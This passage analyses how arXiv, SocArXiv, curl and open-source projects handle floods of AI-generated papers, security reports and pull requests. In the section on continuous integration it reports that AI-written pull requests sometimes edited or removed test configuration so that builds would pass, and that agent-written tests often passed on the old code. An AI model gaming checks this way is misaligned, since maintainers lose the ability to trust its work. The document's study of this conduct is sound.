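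Sigurðsson later described a milder policy. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement. In "a number of cases" arXiv requires peer-reviewed papers, and it usually lifts this condition after three. All co-authors normally share responsibility, but only if they agreed to be listed. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

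Anyone can confirm a leftover chatbot remark by reading it, and a search will usually show whether a reference exists. But a ban takes more work. According to the news aggregator Particle News, a moderator has to document the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and the author may appeal.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can handle all the cases. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cites a study by Zhenyue Zhao, Ginsparg and others that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Richardson says its estimates imply thousands of affected arXiv papers a year. Pursuing them all will make the decisions and appeals onerous, but if arXiv pursues only a few, authors have little reason to check their references.

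Particle News cites a Columbia University analysis that found fabricated references in about 1 in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026. As a rough estimate, the same rate at arXiv would have meant about 146 papers in September, or roughly 1,750 a year at that volume. Biomedical papers are an imperfect guide to physics or computer science, and Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply a higher number. Even a few hundred cases a month would be a modest addition to 9,000 support tickets, although each would take longer than most tickets. To find them all, arXiv would have to check the reference lists of 40,000 papers, which is practical only with software.

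The ban mainly catches careless people. An author can remove the chatbot's remarks, use software to check that every reference exists, and still submit invented results. Wiki Education's audit of suspected AI text on Wikipedia likewise found few invented sources but many real ones that didn't support the text. arXiv's moderators are even less likely to find such errors, because checking sources in detail is not part of their job. Other clues can also quickly become less useful. Sigurðsson says screening tools have a "short useful lifetime" because both AI tools and submitters change.

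The ban can also hit honest work. If someone runs a sound experiment and then lets a chatbot complete the reference list, invented references prove negligence but don't show that the results are wrong. Dietterich replies that readers can't know which parts the author checked. That is a good reason to reject the paper, but less obviously a reason to exclude all co-authors for a year. Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, nevertheless welcomed the ban. She sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, and notes that honest authors can appeal.

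### The first month of the cap

arXiv received more papers in October than in any previous month, 4.4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. A single month can't show whether the cap slowed growth, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

The cap also doesn't limit total submissions. At two papers each, October's submissions could have come from about 21,000 people, and the total can grow if more people submit. But moderators' work could fall even as the total rises. Dietterich attributes much of the burden to a relatively small proportion of authors who send in many poor papers. If they sent fewer in October and other people sent more good ones, moderators may have had an easier month despite the record total. The number of holds would be a better test of whether the cap reduces moderators'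 work than the number of submissions.

Ginsparg had traced the surge to newcomers a year earlier, but Dietterich blames heavy submitters. Both may be right, since someone who has just learned to generate papers can quickly become a heavy submitter. The endorsement rule may also have kept out many newcomers, leaving established accounts as a larger part of the problem.

A paper counts toward the cap only for the person who submits it, not for its other authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns submitting, and the biologist Avasthi (2026) points out that a paper mill can do the same. arXiv itself tells co-authors to coordinate who submits.

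Avasthi also objects that the cap punishes people who have done nothing wrong, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. The laboratory may lose little, because it can use the same loophole as the paper mill. But a student who wrote all the chapters alone, or an independent researcher without collaborators, has to wait until the next month to submit more. A mistaken rejection also uses up half their monthly allowance.

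Avasthi would rather have arXiv target the few authors who cause the strain. Moderators could already limit individuals, but doing so requires them to judge each case, and disputes over those decisions would take more of their time. arXiv justifies a general cap by saying that moderators' time is scarce and heavy submitters use an unfair share of it. Boboris says the cap will also give arXiv time to improve its tools and work out what to expect from authors who use AI. Avasthi replies that researchers are being restricted because arXiv hasn't built those tools yet, and that it has set no conditions for lifting the cap. She would fast-track papers that link to their data and code, and have software check whether the statistics can be reproduced.

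### SocArXiv's pause on one subject

SocArXiv, a much smaller preprint server for the social sciences, restricted submissions on one subject rather than the rate of submissions. Its *Moderation Policy* (2025) requires a paper to be scholarly work in a suitable field, name its authors correctly and be something they have the legal right to share. Moderators don't verify copyright status or review the quality of the research. Even so, AI-generated and other unsuitable submissions took a long time to read and assess. SocArXiv had no tool for sorting papers by subject, so all its moderators looked at every submission, and they also had to approve every revision.

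In November 2025, SocArXiv stopped accepting most new papers about AI for about three months, though it still considered some empirical studies of AI in society case by case. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant to relieve moderators, encourage authors working on AI to go elsewhere and give SocArXiv time to write a policy. The rule was easy to apply because a moderator can usually recognise the topic from the title and abstract. However, it turned away careful studies of AI models that people had written themselves, and let through generated papers on housing or divorce. A pause like this is worthwhile only if the bad submissions are concentrated in the paused subject.

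SocArXiv accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and about as many as arXiv receives in two and a half days. It also reported a much higher rejection rate, but had no count of total submissions. Since acceptances and the rejection rate both rose, submissions must have grown by more than 20%. If the rejection rate had gone from 20% to 40%, for example, submissions would have grown by 60%. SocArXiv hoped that the extra accepted papers reflected more human research, but nobody rechecked a sample to see whether moderators had let more bad papers through. The pause covered at most the last two months of 2025, so we can't judge its effect from the annual figures.

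The policy that followed in March 2026 is meant to reduce AI-generated content and the work of moderating it, and to encourage authors to disclose their tools. SocArXiv also says it is happy to turn away work that would fit better on another server, such as aiXiv, which accepts papers produced by language models (quoted in Price, 2026).

### Where the turned-away work goes

Endorsement is hardest on people who don't know anyone in their field. Researchers without an institutional address already needed someone to vouch for them, so the January rule mostly affected newcomers with an institutional address. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor, but someone at a small college or a hospital may have nobody to ask. arXiv says that people who can't get an endorsement can still post the paper on their own website or send it to a journal. Either way the paper reaches fewer readers, and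 a journal often takes months to publish it.

Richardson notes that in computer science and AI, having a paper on arXiv can itself bring status, because the site has partly taken over the role of journals and conferences. This gives people a reason to submit weak papers and makes exclusion more harmful to those who write good ones.

Moderators can also make mistakes about originality. Hahn (2026), in *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, objects to arXiv's rejection of her submission for lacking "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". She cites evidence that publication decisions are poor indicators of scientific quality, which has led reformers to favour posting work first and letting the field judge it later. The faster moderators have to decide, the more often they are likely to reject an unusual paper that the field should have had the chance to judge.

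Two of arXiv's rules explicitly leave the checking to journals and conferences. Reviews and position papers in computer science must first be accepted there, as must later papers from some authors who have served a ban. Those venues have little spare capacity. Achim's data showed that journals already have to send more invitations to find each reviewer. ACL Rolling Review's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) shows a similar strain at a peer-review service for conferences in computational linguistics. The service required all authors to register as reviewers or senior reviewers and threatened to reject their papers unread if they didn't. Reviewers who failed to deliver on time would lose access to the reviews of their own papers. The service was itself growing, and arXiv's new rule was less than two months old, so the rule is unlikely to have been the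 main cause of the strain.

arXiv's rules create new work for referees when an author who would have been content with arXiv now seeks formal acceptance. Many surveys would have gone to a journal anyway, and for those the rules only delay the preprint. Other authors will skip peer review altogether. After the October 2025 rule, the Stanford Digital Repository invited the university's computer scientists to post their review articles and position papers there, where they can get a permanent identifier without waiting for a journal.

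## Security reports to curl, first false and then true

arXiv's moderators can accept a paper without establishing that its results are right. The people who handle security reports for curl have to find out whether each reported flaw exists, because phones, cars, televisions and servers contain some 30 billion copies of the software. In 2025 this team of seven faced a flood of false reports. In 2026 it faced a larger flood of mostly accurate ones, which was harder to cope with.

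Most of the figures come from Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. He isn't neutral, since he sells support for curl and has used a post about the flood of reports to ask companies for funding. But the team publishes reports once they are closed, so other people can check much of his account.

### What one report costs

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week through HackerOne, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Several team members tried to reproduce each problem and questioned the reporter, which took from a few hours to several days. Most reports didn't describe a security problem. Some of those described an ordinary bug, a mistake that doesn't help an attacker, and the team moved these to the public bug tracker.

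For a real vulnerability, the team and the reporter also agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical), and the team traced which versions contained the flaw. The team then gave it a CVE, its number in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours for a report that may be false. Eight reports arrived in one week of July 2025, which by that estimate took 12 to 96 person-hours. Stenberg could spare three hours because curl is his job, but he pointed out that some colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project.

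### False reports for money

In 2019, curl began paying for reports of real vulnerabilities. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave in Brussels, reports that rewards ran from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and that Stenberg thought this was why reporters labelled everything critical. By July 2025 the programme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg had long considered it a success.

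In earlier years, about one report in six was real. By early July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had been confirmed, and in the talk, at the start of 2026, Stenberg put the rate at one in 20 or 30. One report from May 2025 described a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. It included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session, but the session was fake and the function the report named didn't exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

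Obvious AI text was only part of the problem. Stenberg classed about 20% of the 2025 submissions as AI slop. Even a perfect filter for these would have raised the confirmed rate to only a little over 6%, still far below one in six. He also complained of "human slop", equally poor reports with no clear sign of AI, though he often suspected its use. Either much of the AI text went unrecognised or people were sending worse reports for other reasons.

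In May 2025 Stenberg began requiring reporters to say whether they had used AI, and banned anyone who sent slop. Reporters admitted using AI in three or four cases and then stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day, and this also made HackerOne's reputation penalties pointless for newcomers. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Others suggested a fee that curl would refund for a proper report. Stenberg agreed that it would probably reduce the number of reports considerably, but he thought it hostile for a project that tries to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it, and he finds managing money painful. A fee would also have penalized well-meaning people, since many reporters sincerely believed what a chatbot had told them.

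For the same reason, he wasn't sure that ending the rewards would stop the flood, and he expected it to put off some skilled researchers. He announced the decision anyway on 26 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), he called it "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". The rewards ended on 31 January, when the team also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub.

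Fewer reports came in February. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, of 12 February 2026 that he couldn't yet say whether the drop would last or was a temporary effect of the move to GitHub, and that slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub's system proved unsuitable because, for example, it emailed confidential reports in full and gave the team no way to publish invalid ones. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

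### More reports, mostly accurate

Reports began arriving in large numbers again that month, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly all showed signs of AI use, 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, and they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. By late May, in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he put the rate at four to five times that of 2024. The table applies his ratios to a hypothetical 100 reports in 2024.

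| | Reports | Confirmed rate | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15–16% | 15–16 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | about 5% | 10–13 |
| Spring 2026, over a full year | 400–500 | 15–16% | 60–80 |

Measured by its confirmed rate, curl had recovered to its old level, but the team had four or five times as many real vulnerabilities to repair. In mid-2025, it received two reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, or about one vulnerability every ten weeks. In 2026, it received about a report a day and confirmed 15–16%, or about one vulnerability a week. About another 43% of the 2026 reports described ordinary bugs, which added about three more repairs a week.

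Some days were much worse than the averages suggest. On 14 May, a public holiday, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as the team had received over two months in 2024 (*Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026). The team hurried to assess them because another such day could come at any time. By 12 June, 18 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, the most ever for a single version (*Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026). Stenberg wrote in his notes on that release that the focus on vulnerabilities had left the team with fewer new features than it wanted.

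Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week, and he was now working more than ever. He wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates. In April, he noted in his *Daniel's week* emails that very few of the people sending reports ever contributed a fix.

Users benefited because each confirmed report led to a fix. But almost all the flaws were of low or medium severity, so the team spent most of its time on problems that were real but seldom dangerous.

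### A month without reports

The team took July off from vulnerability reports. It closed the HackerOne form, ignored emailed reports and postponed the next release by two weeks. Customers with support contracts still got full service, under the terms in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026). Bug reports and pull requests stayed open.

Only one vulnerability report came in during the break, to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), he called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing features and working on neglected code. The closure didn't lead any company to buy a support contract, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried.

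Stenberg had feared an avalanche of reports when the form reopened on 3 August. The first arrived within 30 minutes, but only seven came in the first week, one of them describing a real low-severity flaw (*Daniel's week*, August 2026). At the spring rate, more than 30 would have arrived during July, so most of those reports hadn't simply been held until the form reopened. Some reporters may have lost interest, and several may have found the same flaw. Other security teams that Stenberg belongs to had stayed open, and their reports hadn't really slowed down.

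By 5 September the quiet had ended, and the team had an "extensive queue" of reports, most of them from Aisle, a company that uses AI to look for flaws (*Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026). A pause in assessments just before a release had added to the queue.

Closing the report form keeps out true reports as well as false ones, so the harm depends on what people find while it is closed. In early August, Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had gained anything from the closure, though he said it would surprise him. Six weeks later, the team received a report of one of the worst flaws in curl for years. If someone had found that flaw at the start of July, they couldn't have reported it through the form.

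### Minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on its public GitHub tracker, and kept only high and critical ones private. In recent years the team could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions were below high severity. A maintainer labels each public report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment before the team sets a severity or decides there is no vulnerability. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invited outsiders to challenge those decisions.

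Stenberg acknowledged that a public report takes as much work as a private one. He hoped more people would share the work by proposing fixes or spotting similar mistakes in nearby code before a release. Public reports could also let Linux distributions prepare their updates sooner.

The risk is that attackers can read about a flaw before users can install the fix. curl already posted its fixes for minor flaws publicly before a release, but without saying they concerned security. Now the security problem is visible from the day someone reports it, while the CVE entry that alerts most users may follow several weeks later. Stenberg called the longer opportunity for attackers "unfortunate" and saw no way to avoid it. He was less worried that someone would post a serious flaw by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

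### Forty-five findings from one scanner

The first large batch under the new policy came from OSS Scanner, a service that the AI company Anthropic runs to look for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. A curl maintainer had signed the project up in late October. On 5 November an automated email listed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the 45 as separate reports over several days to soften the impact on the team. He reported these verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

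| Team's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner was very good at finding mistakes but poor at judging whether they mattered for security. It identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 5 (11%) were the vulnerabilities it claimed, somewhat below the usual share for 2026. The share was lower partly because the team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. Some of the other 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities under the standard the team used in spring.

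The completely wrong finding suggested a patch that would have replaced correct code and introduced the vulnerability the finding warned about. Some other patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg published the results. Users had never run into most problems of this kind, and he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

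Other AI-assisted reviews had also overstated what they found. In May, someone scanned curl with Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and sent the team five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. In June, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed curl for a week, apparently with OpenAI's models, and raised 22 issues. The team treated one of them as a vulnerability.

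Yet OSS Scanner had also found September's serious flaw, before curl joined the programme. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September, and the team confirmed it within hours. The flaw affected uploads over HTTP/2, which carries several transfers over one connection. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl discarded the memory for that transfer but kept a reference to it. curl could then place data from the server in the same memory and treat part of that data as the address of code to run. An attacker could in principle take control of the program, though many conditions had to be right and a crash was much more likely.

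The team rated the flaw high severity. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), it had published only two others at that level since 2021. It released the fix two weeks early, on 14 October. The Mythos report in May had covered HTTP/2 and stated that it found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, the class this flaw belongs to. Unless the flaw was introduced after May, that scan missed it.

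So the team can't judge the scanner by the November batch alone. If it left the programme to avoid trivial findings, it might also miss the next serious one, and it can't estimate from a single serious flaw how often that would happen. The September report also came from a named person, with a complete demonstration that Stenberg praised, whereas the November findings came in an automated email. Someone at Anthropic may have checked the September report much more carefully before sending it.

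### Why trivial findings still need an answer

People who object to AI have told Stenberg to "ignore the slop". He replies that the false reports had practically stopped by spring 2026, and that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter how someone found it. Some maintainers also sell support contracts that require them to provide secure releases.

The team also has to assess a finding to learn whether it is trivial, and even then it can be hard to tell. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then withdrew it and called it "just a bug" (*Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026).

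The curl team assigns its own CVEs, but a reporter can appeal its decisions to MITRE, an organisation that helps run the CVE programme. The team considered dismissing all low-severity issues but decided against it because someone else would then assign CVEs to the real vulnerabilities among them.

One reporter made such an appeal in February 2026. curl had a mistake in how it compared a website's name with its security certificate, but it mattered only if the name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. An attacker would also have needed a suitable certificate and, in most cases, access to the user's machine. The team had fixed the mistake in December but refused to assign a CVE. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times and agreed with curl on 24 June, after a dispute that lasted more than four months and led to no changes in the software.

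Issuing a CVE just to avoid an argument would shift work to others. Each one prompts security staff around the world to check their systems and install updates, which adds up to a lot of work because curl has an enormous number of users. Stenberg therefore wants to refuse more reports of strange combinations of settings that no real program would use. This risks wrongly rejecting a valid report, because as the team raises its threshold, it relies more on its own idea of how people use curl, and it admits that it doesn't know all the ways they do.

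### The same change elsewhere

Curl stopped paying rewards, moved to GitHub and back, and began receiving better reports all within about two months, so its figures can't show how much each change contributed. Ending rewards may have led fewer people to send unchecked chatbot output. But curl then received a larger surge of reports than any it had seen while paying, so money can't have been necessary to attract them. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid rewards said its security reports had risen by 600%.

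The reports most likely improved because the tools got better and people used them better, since the improvement began while curl was still paying for reports. In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that he hadn't seen a single valid security report made with AI help (collected in Willison's *7 posts tagged "daniel-stenberg"*, 2026). By October the team had worked through 809 possible problems found with two AI tools and fixed about 15% of them (*Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025). In December, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication, though two of that week's six reports were slop (*Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025). Skilled users seem to have got good results some months before strangers did.

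The Linux kernel went through a similar change at about the same time. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, said its security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week, an increase he attributed to slop. From the start of 2026 it received five to ten a day, and most were correct (Willison, 2026). The project had to bring in more maintainers. Its reports grew at least elevenfold overall, much more than curl's, and curl's changes to its rewards cannot explain that growth.

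More than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the version-control program git, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing more reports of decent quality. People who follow him and had noticed the trend were the most likely to answer, so the poll shows that the change was widespread but not how large it typically was.

The kernel's maintainers also had trouble with duplicate reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*). Maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports and explaining that someone had already fixed the problem. As at curl, many reports overstated the danger. Most bugs sent to the security team were ordinary ones, according to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in another Slashdot story on Torvalds (2026).

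The Linux kernel adopted a public-reporting rule months before curl did. Under its guidance on security bugs, anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day. Reports must also be short and include a tested demonstration, according to Tom's Hardware's story on Torvalds and AI bug reports. If researchers often find the same bugs, an attacker with the same tools may already know about a minor flaw, which makes curl's October decision look less risky. This argument is less convincing for flaws that are hard to find, like the one in September, which are mostly the ones curl would want to keep private.

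## Tests before human review of code contributions

When curl stopped taking vulnerability reports in July 2026, it kept accepting pull requests. Stenberg had written in January that AI-written changes were causing trouble in other projects but not in curl, because nobody there needs to look at a pull request until it has passed 200 automatic checks. A computer can run the code in a pull request, but a person has to investigate the claim in a vulnerability report. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) treats curl as an example of automation reducing maintainers' work.

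### From pull request to maintained code

When a contributor opens a pull request, software builds the program and runs the project's tests, which compare what the code does with what it should do. Programmers call this continuous integration. Other tools may check the code's style or look for known types of security mistakes. A maintainer then reads the change, asks for revisions and, if satisfied, merges it into the project, where it may need maintenance for years.

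Suppose someone adds an option to a program that converts images. Tests can show that the program still builds and that the old options still give the right results for the test images. They can't show whether anyone wants the new option, whether it fits the design or whether the next person will understand the code. Security can be checked only in part, since a scanner can recognise a known mistake but not every way an attacker might misuse the option. In *A human in control* (2026), Stenberg describes tests, tools and extra human readers as imperfect ways to reduce the number of errors.

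### When the checks save time

curl's rule saves time only if maintainers can leave a failing pull request alone until its author fixes it. Sometimes the author isn't at fault. curl's documentation warns that checks can fail because a download service is down or a Windows test hangs. With 200 checks, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a failure in each would leave 18% of perfect changes with at least one failed check. Someone then has to notice the mistake or run the checks again.

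Contributors also mustn't be able to weaken the checks. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, give examples of changes that edited or removed the project's test configuration so that the build would pass. A maintainer who looks only at the build result would miss this.

Contributors usually write the tests for anything new, and those tests may not show whether the change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined a small sample of 30 merged changes in which AI coding agents had tried to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement on the main task, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 28 changes with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so passing them was not evidence that the change worked. A maintainer can easily check for this fault by running the new tests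 on the old code. Nearly half of the changes also altered the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) is the most direct measure of what tests leave to human reviewers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes were attempts at 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real open-source issues that uses automatic tests to grade solutions. The main analysis used only attempts that had passed those tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

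The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They accepted between a third and a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Even when METR scaled the results so that 68% counted as 100%, about half of these AI changes would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or not solving the problem.

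Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that a maintainer had once accepted, although they rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement must have concerned finishing touches, so a single maintainer's verdict is a noisy standard for judging either people or models.

METR's set-up put the models at a disadvantage by giving them one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would have. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests, which helped the models. The problems were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines. OpenAI has pointed out that tests written for one change can reject other valid solutions, but METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

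The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, when Anthropic released the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models are much stronger and probably do better. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter publications, includes no repeat of the study as of mid-November 2026.

In the study, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many more of the failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. This matters for reviewers whatever the current share is, because the same tests then save them less work. Suppose 100 changes arrive and 20 are worth merging. If the tests stop 60, people read 40, or two for each change they merge. If 70 of a better model's changes pass the tests and still only 20 are worth merging, people read 3.5 for each one they merge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next model compared, mainly improved code quality, which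 helps reviewers directly.

### Acceptance in large datasets

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers 456,535 pull requests that five AI coding agents had opened on GitHub by 22 June 2025. A later version of the dataset, *AIDev* (2026), contains 932,791. Fewer than 2% of the original set went to projects with more than 500 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Many of the others probably came from people using an agent on their own code, so the total is a poor measure of the load on volunteers.

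In the popular projects, maintainers accepted the agents' changes less often than human ones. Changes by one agent, OpenAI's Codex, got through review faster than human changes, which Li and colleagues considered a possible sign of superficial review. One developer submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after submitting 176 in three years without one.

Acceptance rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study counts. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers 7,156 pull requests from AIDev, all of which were closed and had at least one comment or review from someone other than the author. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports averages over different types of task.

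| Agent | Accepted, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* | Accepted, *A Task-Level Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 78% | 83% |
| Cursor | 75% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 72% | 66% |
| GitHub Copilot | 68% | 45% |
| Devin | 62% | not available |

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies based largely on AIDev have conflicting findings on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than human ones, and whether maintainers accept them more or less often. A fairer comparison, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that when the same people worked on the same projects, their pull requests made with Claude Code were merged less often than those they wrote themselves. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), acceptance was higher in the fourth quarter than in the first for Claude, Copilot and Devin, but was at its lowest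 in the fourth for Codex and Cursor.

Reviewers seem to do somewhat more work on AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated. It also cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and an average over review conversations leaves those out.

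Maintainers can accept poor code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. Maintainers merged 73.5% of them, including many that triggered new quality warnings and some that triggered new security warnings, which nobody visibly discussed.

Some of the review work comes after merging. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent changes and 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of human changes needed one, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. The same agent supplied 69.6% of the fixes, so people often didn't have to write them, but someone still had to check each one. Longer-term results are less settled. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed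 Code* (2026), conclusions about how long agents' code lasts depend on how researchers measure it.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

AIDev identifies agents by traces such as account names, so it misses people who paste in a chatbot's code without saying so. Raskin and colleagues relied on maintainers' judgments instead. They searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or label, and found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026. Maintainers merged 11 of them. They closed the rest, usually after very little discussion, and half within about six hours.

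The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed at about that level in June and July. Some of the rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any labelled cases, and half of those had fewer than five. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454 cases and click, a Python library for command-line programs, had 291, together making up 42% of the total.

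These figures are a minimum because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* found that, across 294 widely used projects, pull requests increased in 2025 and the share merged fell. That study had no natural comparison group, so it used earlier data to estimate what 2025 would have looked like. Together, the two studies suggest that extra work was common but that relatively few projects had a severe flood of pull requests.

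Maintainers gave no reason in 439 of the labelled cases and mentioned a failed build in only 42. They more often said that the change made no sense (122), broke the project's AI policy (141) or looked AI-generated (117), and tests couldn't have settled most of these objections. Tests may still stop many bad changes, though, because maintainers who ignore failing pull requests, as curl's do, have no reason to label them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that failing builds and tests were among the main causes of rejection in a separate sample of agents' pull requests.

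The labels also can't show that AI wrote the code, since an inexperienced person can submit a pointless change too. Only 4% of the authors protested, which suggests that few were wrongly accused, but this is weak evidence because some wrongly accused people will have left without protesting.

### Disclosure, limits and closed doors

Most projects with a policy on AI still allow it. Chiang reports that on 20 November 2026 the policy-tracking website Open Source Says No listed 221 large or important projects, 24 of which banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others set conditions. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand the code they submit, and penalises low-effort AI work. Transformers restricts AI in first contributions, and the programming tool typescript-eslint allows AI-written code if a person writes the description.

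Disclosure rules help honest contributors more than they help reviewers find dishonest ones. In the sample labelled as slop, 14% of authors disclosed AI use at the start and under 2% did so when asked. The sample excludes authors who disclosed AI use and submitted good work, so the overall disclosure rate may well be higher. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found more disclosure in projects with explicit policies.

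Some rules require evidence that is easy to check. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that closes pull requests without proof of testing, such as a screenshot. Like the quotations that Wiki Education asks for, this leaves the slow part to the contributor. But mentors in open-source projects have received AI-generated screenshots of screens that didn't exist.

Some contributors to Apache DataFusion, a system for querying data, sent ten or more pull requests in a day. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes how the project responded by limiting how many open pull requests each person may have. GitHub has offered such a limit to all projects since 17 June 2026. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, which is a simple form of vouching. Since 28 October, they have also been able to automatically exempt accounts that are above a certain age or have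 enough merged changes.

Unlike arXiv's monthly cap, this limit adjusts to reviewer capacity. A contributor can submit another change only after a maintainer has merged or closed an earlier one. But a maintainer who rejects bad changes quickly also frees their author to send more. The limit wouldn't have stopped most of the labelled slop. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, so even a lifetime limit of one each would have prevented only 712, or 40%.

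Projects can also refuse all outside pull requests, either by accepting them only from collaborators, the people with direct access, or by turning pull requests off. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that tldraw, a toolkit for drawing in web apps, and another project, Flue, refuse outside pull requests, partly because most are AI-generated. Their maintainers prefer to run their own agents. If a contributor has only passed a problem to an agent, a maintainer who knows the code can do the same with better instructions, so the useful part of the contribution is the description of the problem. Since 29 June GitHub has also let projects accept issues, the posts that describe problems, only from collaborators. This worries Chiang more than the limits on pull requests, because people who can't program mainly report problems through issues.

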